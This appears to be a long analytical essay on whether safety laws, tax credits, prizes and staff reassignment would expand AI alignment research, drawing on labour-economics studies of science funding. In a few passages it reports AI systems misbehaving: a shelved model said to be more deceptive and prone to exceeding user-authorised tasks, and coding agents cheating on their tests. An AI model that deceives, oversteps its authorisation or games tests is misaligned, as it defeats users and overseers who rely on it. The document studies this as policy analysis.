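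Alignment research is likely to be the cheapest way for companies to comply when regulators measure behaviour that a filter or a report can't change, the penalty is large, and researchers already have a promising method. A cap on how often coding agents cheat on their tests would fit these conditions well, but none of the rules in force contains one.

### Models withdrawn, shelved and delayed

Companies held back several important models in 2026. If safety pressure moves people and computing power into alignment research, these cases should show some sign of it.

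The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos was the clearest case of legal pressure. It lasted 19 days, long enough to negotiate, adjust some filters or change who has access, but hardly long enough for a research project. There are no public figures showing that Anthropic moved anyone into alignment research because of it, or that OpenAI did so because of its restricted launch of GPT-5.6. Given the government's concerns, there is no particular reason to expect such a shift.

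OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test because its problem was alignment. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised.

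OpenAI held the model back because it was poorly aligned, though no law required it to. Losing a launch this way is the kind of incentive Tegmark wants a law to create. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In between, it may have put many more researchers on the problem, or it may have trained again with methods it already had. It has not published figures that would show which it did. The episode shows that a company will give up a release over alignment, but not whether it then does more alignment research.

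The best evidence that people moved comes from Anthropic. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had slowed itself down by postponing the main training run for its next generation of models at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no accident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

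In the preceding months Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were moving when Amodei wrote, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. So at least one frontier developer can quickly move many skilled people into this work, without waiting for universities to train new ones.

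The figures don't include how many of the people who moved went into alignment research. Security staff protect the model from theft, and safeguards staff build misuse filters. Both jobs matter, but neither makes the model better aligned. If 150 people moved and split evenly among security, safeguards and alignment, alignment gained 50. If most of them went to fix the company's computer security, where Anthropic says it has found and repaired more than 18,000 problems, alignment gained far fewer.

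It is also unclear why Anthropic did this. No law required it, but Anthropic had reasons to expect one. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discusses how Amodei's proposals might fare once Democrats take control in January. The European Commission was also asking Anthropic about its safety practices that month. Companies sometimes act early to prepare for a rule, or to make a harsher one seem unnecessary. Public criticism and the employees' fears could also explain the move.

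Comparing Anthropic with a similar company under less pressure might separate these causes. But Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI announced a similar step for its next flagship model a few hours later. Both companies faced the same governments and the same news.

The six-week delay to Anthropic's training run buys very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

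The transfer of staff may matter more than two or three days of delay. A hundred people working for six weeks contribute about 12 person-years of work, or 100 if they stay for a year. Whether that work produces better methods depends on how good they are at it.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.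 Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer inadequate almost beyond words.

There is even less evidence on computing power. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), the team received 1% to 2%. This is a single case and some years old, but it is a reason to ask companies for records of what their safety teams received rather than rely on announcements.

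### What voluntary pressure can do

Amodei argues that companies can push one another towards safety without a law, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few people have done so. If this is right, competition for talent already rewards some safety work, because a developer with a bad reputation has to pay more for good researchers or do without them.

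This account is plausible, but it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suggests that job candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what researchers care about. The race can also be slow. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own in September 2023.

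Anthropic's framework shows how competition can weaken a voluntary promise. It originally committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safety measures. This worked like a private version of Tegmark's licence, since Anthropic could not build its next model until it had made enough progress on safety. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses.

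The decision makes sense if rivals would have gone ahead anyway. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies say every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. But a company that can cancel its promise when it becomes expensive to keep gives its researchers a weak deadline. Anthropic also chose the six-week delay in November and can end it at any time. A law would be harder to abandon and would also hold back competitors.

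### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei wants Congress to turn several of these steps into law. The proposed legislation would have five parts.

1. Companies would assess the risks, including those from misalignment, whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
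3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. The government could block a model that became more capable without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three would produce documents and tests that make it harder for a company to hide a misaligned model. Evaluators inside the company could also see whether its alignment team had the people and computers it was supposed to have, and that information alone would fill much of the gap in the evidence. The waiting period would give alignment researchers more time with each new model before the next one arrived, if the company used the time that way.

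Only the fifth part would make alignment a condition of doing business. It comes close to the case in the economic models where capability is worth little without matching safety, so researchers move to whichever is lagging. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a similar requirement. Its effect would depend largely on what counted as a matching safety improvement. If better data-centre security were enough, companies would invest in that instead of alignment research.

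The AI Futures Project supports the first three parts and would like a longer waiting period. It thinks the fifth is the wrong tool for now, because people will inevitably dispute whether a model is safe enough while the science of risk assessment is so immature. It would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which inspectors can measure.

This reflects a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz calls this view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which careful people following good procedures can solve the problem. Lifland expects solving alignment to take many years of slowed development and probably a deal with China. If Amodei is right, moving 100 good engineers into safety could make a real difference, and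 a law that forced every developer to do the same would make a larger one. The same law would raise spending long before it produced a solution if Lifland is right.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, raised a different objection, calling the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can gain from expensive rules because they can afford a team of resident evaluators more easily than start-ups can. They can also help write rules that match what they already do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic has long faced this accusation for supporting regulation.

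In October the press obtained a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than the leading bill in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he did not consider it clearly better than no law at all. A company that helped replace several strict laws with one mild one would save a great deal on compliance.

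The November plan fits the accusation less well, because a company looking only for protection from competitors could have asked for rules that burden it less. Amodei says that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs.

For alignment research, the more worrying kind of capture would be a standard built around leading companies' existing methods. Such a standard would reward them for work they have already done and make approval even harder for a newcomer with an unfamiliar method. Public standards and independent evaluators would help. Companies can also lobby the officials who run a secret framework, so leaving the law unwritten would not help.

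### Tax credits, procurement and prizes

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks governments should reward safety instead of punishing its absence. Arbel made this argument in April 2026, before the federal interventions, when strict regulation looked politically impossible in Washington. Rewards are easier for legislators to pass, and regulators might later learn what to require from the research that the rewards fund.

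The main proposal is a tax credit for safety research. Arbel models it on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies tax credits for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs for these diseases followed. Those companies already had plenty of money, as AI companies do now, and the credit changed which projects they spent additional money on. The comparison is encouraging, but it is much harder for a regulator to check that a project is about alignment than to check that a company is testing a drug on patients with a particular rare disease.

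As a rough example, suppose a developer already spends $100 million a year on alignment and the government refunds 20% of it. If the refund leads the company to do 10% more alignment research, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of additional research. If the company also relabels $50 million of capabilities research as alignment, the government pays another $10 million and gets no additional research. The government could limit the credit to spending above the previous year's level, which would cut the refund for real alignment research to $2 million, but relabelling would then become the easiest way for the company to collect the credit.

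Arbel recognises that companies might misuse subsidies and recommends audits, but considers elaborate cheating unlikely. Arbel argues that AI companies already spend as much on capabilities as they want to, so they would gain little by diverting a modest subsidy and would risk their reputations. But a company could relabel its existing work as alignment research without diverting any money, and the new label might even be accurate if the work helps both alignment and the product. Subsidies for clean cars had a similar problem.

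Other rewards would go to customers. A business that bought a certified AI system might get a tax credit worth 10% of the price. American tax breaks for efficient appliances led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign products for the American market, and Arbel hopes an AI credit would influence foreign developers in the same way. The certificate would cover qualities that customers don't fully pay for, such as resistance to deceptive behaviour. Unlike a research credit, the customer credit would depend on results, so companies couldn't qualify by relabelling their research. But someone would first have to devise a test for deception that a deceptive model couldn't pass.

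Arbel also suggests patents that require the owner to license a safety method to everyone at a modest price. The fees would ease the problem that companies gain little from discoveries their rivals can copy, and competitors could still use the method. This might work for a new monitoring technique, but it would help less with an insight about training that a rival could use without anyone outside noticing.

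Prizes would be the cheapest option. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, on the condition that they publish some of their safety methods. As evidence that honours work, Arbel cites a US programme that recognises safe workplaces. Its members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, though some of that gap probably existed before they joined, because safe workplaces are more likely to apply. A medal could still matter to researchers, who care about status among their peers.

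Procurement involves more money. Arbel would give developers with strong safety records priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. But in 2026 the government used its buying power against Anthropic, which had tried to keep some limits on how the military could use its models. According to the Center for American Progress, the Department of Defense has been fighting in court since February to label the company a "supply chain risk". Those limits concerned how people use the models, not alignment, but the dispute may still make developers doubt that a reputation for caution will help them win federal contracts.

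## How readily researchers change subject

Acemoglu and colleagues' model of clean and dirty technology assumes that scientists lose nothing by changing subject. In practice, they have to learn a new literature, find new collaborators and give up work they may enjoy. Economists call this loss, or the payment that would persuade somebody to accept it, a switching cost. If switching costs are high, a safety rule, tax credit or prize could make alignment research much more profitable and still attract few people from other subjects.

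### The price of a small change in biomedical research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own topics when they compete for grants. It also sets aside money for topics it chooses and invites scientists to apply. One such call asked for new technologies to study the microbes in the human body. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to measure how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction.

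Myers first scored how close each call was to each scientist's earlier publications. The scoring algorithm looks for topics that two documents share and gives more weight to rare ones. Its score for documents a and b is

similarity(a, b) = Σ (λa × λb) / f,

where the sum runs over all topics, λ rises with the number of times a document mentions the topic, and f is how common the topic is in the whole literature. If one topic is 100 times rarer than another, sharing it counts for 100 times as much. Two papers on the Zika virus therefore score far higher than two papers that merely both discuss infection.

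Myers then examined more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call to see what made an application more likely. Scientists applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairings. Raising the similarity between scientist and call by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, added 12 to 24 applications per 10,000 pairings, depending on the method. Raising the money on offer by one standard deviation added two to five. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

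Money seems to have a weak effect partly because a scientist who sees a large fund expects many others to apply for it. When Myers accounted for the number of competitors each scientist would expect, the estimated effect of money rose by roughly 70% to 90%, but similarity still mattered three to six times as much.

These changes of direction are small. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested Zika vaccines in monkeys. The next project might be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, or a new way to track genetic changes in viruses. These range from one standard deviation closer to the Zika work than the average next project to one standard deviation further from it.

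The published abstract says only that a small change of this kind takes a substantial amount of funding. The abstract of the 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published article's online appendix still uses the fourfold figure as an illustration. The figure refers to expected funding, which is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could reach it by doubling both.

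The NIH paid a much smaller premium than that. Its grants for topics it chose were about 8% to 22% larger than comparable open grants, which helps to explain why most applicants were already working on similar topics.

An AI company would probably not have to quadruple anyone's salary either. Grants mainly pay for research costs such as equipment and assistants, and researchers will presumably move further from their current subject for a pay rise than for the same sum in grant money. NIH staff also told Myers that they often choose neglected subjects to fund. Scientists may have been avoiding some of these for reasons unrelated to their own past work, in which case part of the money needed to attract them compensates for an unattractive topic.

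Myers concludes that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than offset the high cost of getting researchers to switch subjects. Before applying, applicants for both kinds of grant had published an average of roughly 17 papers as first or last author. Afterwards, applicants for the targeted grants averaged 10.3 such papers and the others 9.0. A government that pays a lot to attract people into alignment might similarly attract unusually good ones. However, the biomedical scientists chose whether to apply, while an AI company under a legal deadline might transfer whoever it could most easily spare.

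An application is also only a promise to do research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European and NIH health programmes and found that strategic funding changed the projects funders supported more than it changed the resulting papers.

For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers and found that projects commonly change direction between grant and publication because of accidents, failures and new collaborators. A researcher funded to work on alignment could drift away from it in the same way, especially if a more commercially useful result turned up halfway through.

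### Which inventors responded to energy prices

Clean energy is a closer parallel to AI in that most of its inventors work with companies. In *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2025) studied how individual inventors respond when clean electricity becomes more profitable. The detailed estimates used here come from their 2023 working paper, which covers 873,256 people who had patented a way of generating electricity.

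Dugoua and Gerarden sort the technologies into three groups. Clean ones include solar, wind and nuclear power, dirty ones burn coal, oil or gas, and intermediate ones cover more efficient combustion and power from plant matter or waste. Most inventors specialise. On average, 30% of those active in energy patented only in clean technologies, 60% only in dirty or intermediate ones, and 10% in both.

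When natural gas is expensive, solar and wind power compete with it more easily, so inventing a better solar panel pays more. After American companies learned to extract gas from shale, prices in North America fell sharply in 2009. Prices elsewhere did not follow for years because gas is hard to ship overseas. Inventors in different countries therefore faced different incentives at the same time.

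Dugoua and Gerarden assigned each inventor an average gas price based on the countries where the inventor's employers held energy patents. They then compared each inventor's output across years, after removing changes common to everyone. A 10% rise in the gas price led inventors who already had a clean patent to produce about 5% more clean patents. Over three years, it also raised the number of people entering clean technology by about 6% among those with no earlier patents and about 5% among those from dirty or intermediate energy. Inventors from outside energy showed no clear response.

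Much of the evidence comes from a fall in gas prices, which made clean research less attractive in North America. Using it to predict how researchers would respond to a new incentive assumes that they take up a subject as readily as they drop one. That is doubtful where newcomers need training, so the estimates may be somewhat too high.

Dugoua and Gerarden use their results to predict the effect of a carbon price of $51 a ton, which would raise the average gas price by 54%. Over ten years, clean patenting would be 26% higher than if it had stayed at its 2014 rate. Incumbents would supply 71% of the increase.

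Suppose this pattern held for alignment, and 100 alignment papers came from researchers with the same mix of backgrounds as the inventors of clean patents, with capabilities research in place of dirty and intermediate energy. An incentive as strong as the carbon price would then add 26 papers.

| Authors' earlier work | 100 existing papers | 26 additional papers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, with or without capabilities | 46 | 18.5 |
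| Nothing published | 32 | 6.1 |
| A field outside AI | 19 | −0.3 |
| Capabilities but not alignment | 4 | 1.7 |

The existing papers add up to 101 because of rounding, and the −0.3 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

People who had not worked on alignment before wrote more than half of the existing papers, but they write less than a third of the additional papers that a new incentive produces. The first share is larger because it includes people who would have entered the field without the incentive, such as students who followed a supervisor into it and engineers who joined a company already working on it. A government that looked at who wrote last year's alignment papers could therefore badly overestimate how many newcomers a new law would bring.

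The last row is less discouraging than it looks for anyone who hopes to turn capabilities researchers into alignment researchers. Inventors from dirty and intermediate energy responded to prices about as strongly as incumbents did, but they added little because so few of them were already crossing over. Another 16 of the 46 papers in the first row would come from people who had worked on both subjects, so about a fifth of all the papers would have an author with capabilities experience.

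The large contribution from incumbents may not carry over fully to AI. An inventor with several projects can file more clean patents by dropping other work, but someone who already works on alignment full time has no other work to drop. That person could still produce more with additional assistants or computing power, so the response to a law would depend heavily on whether companies gave their existing alignment teams more computers.

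### How far alignment is from capabilities research

Both studies suggest that people move more readily to subjects near their own. How readily AI researchers would move into alignment therefore depends largely on how different it is from capabilities research, and the difference is often small. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, so changing subject can mean replacing a lot of expensive equipment. But a frontier developer's alignment and capabilities researchers can use the same chips, code and models.

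Alignment and capabilities research often require the same skills. The undated post *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, written mainly for capabilities researchers, lists alignment problems that are also basic problems in machine learning, including learning what people want from a few examples, getting a model to behave well in situations unlike its training, and removing particular knowledge from a trained model. The post also advises alignment researchers to keep up with capabilities work, because a change in how developers build models can require new ways of studying them.

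Someone could apply the NIH similarity score to AI papers. A paper on training coding agents more efficiently and a paper on stopping those agents from cheating would share many rare terms, such as the names of tests and training algorithms. An engineer could probably move from one to the other with little retraining. Interpretability researchers study the same models but try to answer different questions about them, so moving into that field would take somewhat more retraining. A mathematical paper on how an idealised agent ought to reason might share almost none of those terms with either coding paper, and a good engineer could need years to contribute to such work.

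Gautheron (2023) studied how high-energy physicists moved between topics and found that the effort of learning a new topic influenced where they went. Relationships with other researchers mattered most for moves between very different subjects. Physicists with diverse connections changed their interests more, while those with more power tended to keep a stable agenda. If AI is similar, theoretical alignment groups could attract more newcomers by collaborating with engineers than by advertising jobs, and senior capabilities researchers might be the hardest to recruit.

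Similar skills do not remove every obstacle to switching, because people also care about what they work on. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* suggests that many researchers find capabilities work more fun and more tangible. They can watch a model improve and point to a higher score on a standard test, whereas alignment researchers more often work on faults that are hard to measure. A person could have all the skills for alignment work and still want much more money to do it.

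If a law funds alignment research in general, the first researchers to respond will probably be those who have to change their work the least. They will go into subjects such as cleaning up training tasks, which companies already have commercial reasons to fund. It may take more money or time to get people to study how a model behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, or whether today's methods will work on much stronger models. A regulator could therefore count hundreds of new alignment researchers even if only a few had entered the subjects where they were most needed.

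### What employers can do that funders cannot

The NIH can only invite scientists to apply, but an employer can tell its staff to work on something else. Researchers whom Coburn interviewed described institutions abruptly moving malaria researchers onto COVID during the pandemic. So even in biomedicine, where scientists need a large incentive to change topic voluntarily, employers could arrange a much larger change at short notice. They had an emergency to justify it, and the researchers kept their jobs and colleagues.

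Anthropic moved well over 100 staff into alignment, security and safeguards within months, which is the best sign that AI companies can redirect their staff. Moves on that scale would be surprising if people in AI were as hard to redirect as the NIH estimates imply. But the moves don't prove that redirecting them is easy, because a head count leaves out any resulting pay rises, resignations or lost enthusiasm. Some of the staff may also have already wanted to change.

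Reassignment can matter a great deal when capabilities teams are much larger than alignment teams. Suppose a company has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 alignment researchers. A response as large as the one Dugoua and Gerarden predict from the carbon price would add as much work as 26 more alignment researchers. Reassigning a tenth of the capabilities researchers would add 90 people, though it is unclear how well they would do the work.

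Few of the energy inventors in Dugoua and Gerarden's data, however, moved from dirty to clean technology. Only 16% worked independently of any company, so employers could in principle have reassigned many of the others. Some companies probably had no clean business to move them into, and an expert on gas turbines may know little about solar cells. AI companies are better placed to reassign their staff, at least to alignment work that resembles what those staff already do.

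Researchers can also refuse reassignment by leaving. Suppose a capabilities researcher would give up $200,000 a year to stay in that field, and a rival offers capabilities work at the researcher's current pay. A company that moves the researcher to alignment will have to pay about $200,000 a year more or lose the researcher to the rival. This makes it risky for a company to move its best people into alignment if its rivals don't do the same.

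A law that binds every frontier developer would give reassigned researchers less reason to leave, because rivals that also had to move people into alignment to get their models approved would have fewer capabilities jobs to offer. The effect would be weaker if companies outside the law kept hiring, and it would disappear if companies could comply with paperwork alone.

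## How fast the supply of alignment researchers can grow

If a law gave every frontier developer a reason to hire more alignment researchers at the same time, the companies would first compete for existing ones. They can raise pay within weeks, but training a new researcher takes months or years. For a while, companies could spend much more on alignment research and get only a little more of it.

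### How a bigger budget turns into higher pay

Salaries make up most research spending. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) examined how they changed when the US government spent more on research. His data covered 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Pay rose for the aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers whom defence projects needed. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not get similar raises, which suggests that the government's money caused the rise.

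Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reports Goolsbee's estimates of how federal research spending affects scientists' and engineers' pay. Between 1980 and 1984, a military build-up raised this spending by 11% relative to the size of the economy, which increased pay by an estimated 6.2% for physicists and 5% for aeronautical engineers.

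Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on physicists, and then its budget rises by 11% and their pay by 6.2%. The hours of research it already buys now cost $106.2 million. The remaining $4.8 million buys about 4.5% more hours at the new rate, so more than half of the extra money has gone into raising pay. Goolsbee's overall conclusion is milder than this example, but he still finds that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

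When government funding raises researchers' pay, employers who receive none of it have to match the higher pay, so they can afford less research. A safety law could likewise raise what universities and nonprofits have to pay alignment researchers, and so reduce how much research they can afford. It could also make hiring more expensive for the regulator, which needs people with the same skills to check what companies tell it.

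The split of new money between higher pay and more hiring depends on how strongly the supply of researchers responds to pay. If the elasticity of supply is ε, roughly 1/(1 + ε) of a small budget increase goes into higher pay. The table shows the effect of doubling total salary spending in a field of 1,000 researchers who each earn $300,000.

| Elasticity of supply | Researchers afterwards | Pay afterwards |
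|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,260 | $476,000 |
| 2 | 1,587 | $378,000 |

Romer thought the American elasticity was close to the value in the top row, and complained that the federal government had subsidised the demand for scientists for twenty years without asking whether universities would supply more of them. Personal computers and the internet arrived in the 1980s and 1990s, yet American universities awarded about as many computer science degrees at the end of that period as at the start. Students had little idea what scientists earned. When Romer's assistant asked 60 leading graduate science and engineering programmes for their graduates' salaries, none provided them. Universities also had little reason to let science departments expand, and their teaching staff in other subjects were fixed.

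Romer therefore wanted the government to subsidise supply. It could give universities grants for raising the share of students who graduate in science, and give students fellowships for a graduate programme of their choice. There was a precedent in the 1960s, when government support helped create computer science as an academic discipline. Romer noted that the benefits were still growing 40 years later.

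Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, agrees that supply is hard to expand quickly but doubts that it is fixed, mainly because researchers can immigrate. Romer's own figures support this. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded to US citizens each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number awarded to foreigners doubled to 9,000. Policy can also increase the number of researchers a country trains itself. Van Reenen cites a study of Finland, which expanded its technical universities in the 1960s and 1970s. People who grew up near one were more likely to become engineers, and three new universities raised Finnish inventors' US patents by about 20%.

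There is also evidence that public money can increase private research rather than displace it. ITIF (2019), an American technology think tank, summarises a study in which a 10% increase in public defence research led to 4.3% more private research spending. Some of that increase could be higher pay rather than more research.

Alignment should be easier to expand than physics because it is tiny compared with the rest of machine learning, where people have similar skills. A country has to train people for a decade to double its number of physicists, but recruiting a few hundred people from machine learning would double the number of alignment researchers. Supply is probably elastic for engineers who can repair training tasks and inelastic for people who can decide what a new research team should work on.

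Alignment research also depends heavily on computing power. Romer dismissed the argument that research subsidies could at least pay for more equipment, because equipment accounted for only 5% to 7% of university research spending. But in frontier AI, computing power is a major expense, and a developer could give its existing alignment team twice as many chips without hiring anybody or bidding up anyone's pay.

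Scarcity might even lead large companies to hire researchers they don't need. *Defensive Hiring* argues that established American firms have hired researchers partly to push wages beyond what potential competitors can afford, and that this works best when the supply of researchers is inelastic. If a licence depended on alignment work, a leading developer could keep rivals off the market by employing most of the people capable of doing that work.

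### What happened when the NIH budget stopped growing

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government nearly doubled the NIH's budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen reviewed the results in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008) and estimated that the increase was 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of research.

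Laboratories used much of the money to hire postdocs, researchers with doctorates who work on temporary contracts under a senior scientist. The number of foreign-born postdocs grew fastest. American biomedical laboratories kept publishing more papers each year, but their output did not grow much faster than before. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) found that the extra money led people to spend longer as postdocs.

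Then Congress and the Bush administration froze the budget. By 2007 it bought 10.9% less research than at its peak. The NIH made 20% fewer new awards in 2006 than in 2003, while many of the young scientists it had helped to train wanted grants of their own. Applications still rose, because scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. By 2007 successful scientists were submitting about two proposals for every award.

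Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model economists use for investment in factories, in which hiring depends on how fast a budget is growing. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers loses 100 a year to retirement and other jobs. To double in five years, it has to replace those 100 and add 200 more, so it hires 300 people a year. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs to hire only 200 a year to replace those who leave. If training programmes had expanded to produce 300 graduates a year, a third of the graduates would then find no job in the field, even though nobody had cut the budget.

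Repealing a safety law would be worse, because the demand it had created could disappear altogether. Alignment researchers would suffer less than the postdocs did, since many could get well-paid capabilities jobs, but the field would lose them. Even a short gap in funding can drive researchers away. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, as described by the Good Science Project, found that some researchers left when their NIH grant was renewed at least 30 days late.

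People who expect a repeal may also decline to retrain. A company could reassure them with five-year contracts, and a legislature could require developers to set aside money for research staff in case the rule changed. Freeman and Van Reenen similarly suggest that universities save part of each grant to support researchers when funding levels off.

They also recommend growing slowly, because the cost of expansion rises faster than its speed. If the cost of recruiting and training people rises with the square of the number hired in a year, hiring 200 people in one year costs twice as much as hiring 100 in each of two years. This is sensible advice for medical research, but someone who thinks there are only a few years left to solve alignment might reasonably pay double to have the second hundred people a year earlier.

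### How much research an extra grant buys

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, 2011) compared scientists who narrowly won a standard NIH grant with scientists who narrowly missed one. A grant of about $1.7 million led to roughly one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. The effect was small partly because unsuccessful applicants often found money elsewhere and carried on with their research.

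A British study of early-career medical awards, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), likewise found that winners were not published or cited more than unsuccessful applicants, though they later raised more research money.

Both studies followed the applicants, whereas *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) looked at whole laboratories. It found that extra money led to more papers, though the average paper was no more influential. According to Ohio State University's *Federal research funding has positive ripple effects*, most of the additional papers came from projects the grant did not directly pay for, and the scientist who held the grant was often not an author. Students and postdocs increased their output most in percentage terms. Jacob and Lefgren would have missed many of these papers, so research money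 probably buys more than they estimated, including experience for people early in their careers.

The same displacement could reduce the number of researchers that public funding adds to alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute opened a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. If an alignment researcher costs £250,000 a year with overheads, the fund can pay 60 people for a year. If 40 of them would otherwise have found another funder or a job at an AI company, the fund adds 20 researchers. It could still be worthwhile if it let the other 40 study something more useful than a company would have chosen.

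### How many alignment researchers there are

The most careful recent count, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, lists about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety at 67 active organisations, up from McAleese's estimate of 300 in 2022. The largest groups were at the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the testing organisation METR (31) and Google DeepMind (30). OpenAI had 15. Many of these people test models or work on security, so the number working on alignment itself is smaller.

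McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published research, and described the figures as intuitive guesses. Readers thought they were too low. One put DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising as overlooked organisations are found, so the current figure could also be too low by a third to a half. The count also leaves out people who do some safety research alongside other work. The true number in 2025 may have been closer to 1,000, and part of the apparent growth since 2022 comes from better counting.

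McAleese's best-fitting curve has the technical safety workforce growing by 21% a year. A commenter on the post estimated that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If safety grew at 21% and capabilities at 35% for three years, there would be 77% more safety researchers and 146% more capabilities researchers. The ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would have fallen by more than a quarter.

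Anthropic's transfers in 2026 show how much faster a company can add alignment researchers by reassigning staff. If 50 of the staff Anthropic reassigned went into alignment, the transfers added more people than McAleese had counted there the year before. A law that got other developers to do the same could add more people to the field in a few months than it normally gains in a year.

### Which shortage holds the field back

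金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reports a Business Insider interview in which METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said METR would ideally be many times larger and can raise the money, but cannot find enough suitable researchers. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year and had 35 staff, only four more than McAleese had counted in 2025.

That is a high salary for a nonprofit, but capabilities researchers can earn far more. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were. One bonus of that size would pay METR's entire staff at its top advertised salary for more than five years. METR may be able to raise enough money to hire more people at its current pay, but not enough to outbid an AI company for the most experienced people.

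Yet a great many people want to work in AI safety. Fellowships will probably train 2,000 or more in 2026, several times the number of jobs McAleese counted, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months. Garg spent months applying for short-term posts in the field, mostly without success, before cataloguing the projects on offer at MATS and three similar programmes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026). Halberstadt (2026) writes in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of very talented engineers who want to join. Halberstadt argues that worried engineers should take alignment jobs because otherwise someone equally able but less concerned about the danger will take them.

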